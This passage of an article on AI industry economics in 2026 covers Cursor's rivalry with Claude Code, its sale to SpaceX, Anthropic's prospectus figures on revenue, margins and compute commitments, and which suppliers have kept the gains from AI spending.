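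Anthropic entered Cursor's market with Claude Code. According to 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, Anthropic's managers had privately told Cursor that Claude Code would be more of a research project than a big commercial product. By February 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor. Developers posted online that they were cancelling Cursor and moving to Claude Code. Anthropic had also once cut off Windsurf, another coding startup, while Windsurf was in takeover talks.

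Cursor's revenue roughly doubled between February and May despite the cancellations, and large companies came to provide about 60 per cent of it. Cursor also became less dependent on Anthropic by building its own coding model, Composer, from Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sacra says that Composer and a cheaper way of choosing which model handles each request had brought Cursor's gross margin slightly above zero by April.

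In June, the rocket and AI company SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in its own shares, or 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue. That was a large gain for Cursor's owners, although the business had barely begun to cover the cost of running its product. The price reflected expected profits and what SpaceX could do with the company. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that its Grok models improved markedly after training on a lot of Cursor's data.

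### How profitable are the model makers?

Anthropic's accounts became public in October, when it filed the prospectus required to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent.

Anthropic customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much on average, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The average is that high in large part because many of them spent little in 2025. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the same period.

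The price of AI has been falling, but so far this has cost Anthropic little. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those cuts, revenue would have been about 3.5 per cent higher. That difference seems small beside Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year.

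Both figures can be right, because few customers stay with last year's model. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. As the price of AI has fallen, customers have mostly moved to better models, and their bills have gone up.

Anthropic's 15 per cent cost of delivery implies a gross margin of 85 per cent. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats this as an answer to people who doubted that selling AI could be profitable. But the margin leaves out the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent in the same six months on developing future models. A software company can treat its first version as a one-off investment and earn money from it for years, but Anthropic has to replace its best model about twice a year to keep its revenue, so this spending is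 more like a regular running cost. Including it reduces the gross margin to about 26 per cent, before the costs of sales and administration.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that its adjusted operating margin, which excludes both that charge and pay in shares, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

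The greater danger is that Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Its commitments, nearly all for computing, come to about $895 billion over the next two decades. At the end of June its customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Tully finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of its main infrastructure contracts. If rivals forced prices down quickly, Anthropic would still owe the money on those contracts.

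American companies can use cheap Chinese open-weight models, and Cursor's use of Kimi shows that such a model can replace some of what a company used to buy from Anthropic. Airbnb and DoorDash have also adopted Chinese models, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in November 2026. These models limit what a model maker can charge for routine work, but they have much less effect on prices for work that needs the newest model, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from that work.

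Model makers can also earn more by selling applications, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic now supply software vendors and could also compete with them. Salesforce has chosen to cooperate by letting people use its sales and marketing tools inside ChatGPT, and it is exploring charges based on use. Those charges would bring in revenue that doesn't depend on the number of seats sold, but if Salesforce's customers get used to working in ChatGPT, OpenAI will be better placed to ask for a share of that revenue.

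### Who has kept the savings?

Suppliers of computing have had the most dependable income. In the second quarter Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents of each dollar of its $11.6 billion revenue. Tully says that chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If equipment makers received the same share of what Anthropic pays to rent computing, they would get about 38 cents of each dollar of its revenue. The true figure must be lower, because the cloud companies also have to pay for electricity and want a profit.

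The cloud companies are also passing on much of their money. Dubach estimates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $256 billion in 2024. Bank of America calculated that this would use up 94 per cent of the cash left from their operations after payments to shareholders. Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in one recent quarter went on chips that wear out or become outdated within a few years. If demand for AI disappoints, the cloud companies will be left with those chips, and the chip makers will already have been paid.

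All of these figures measure spending. A company that pays $1,000 for tokens saves money only if the agent does work that would otherwise have cost more than $1,000, and company accounts don't record that alternative cost. So it is clear which groups' income has risen, but nobody can yet say what share of the savings each group has kept.

Established vendors have mostly maintained their prices. Salesforce's higher operating margin may include some savings from its own use of agents, but its accounts don't separate these from ordinary cost-cutting. Customers who build their own software keep whatever they save after paying for the agents. Those who still buy software have gained new features but seen little of the predicted fall in price.
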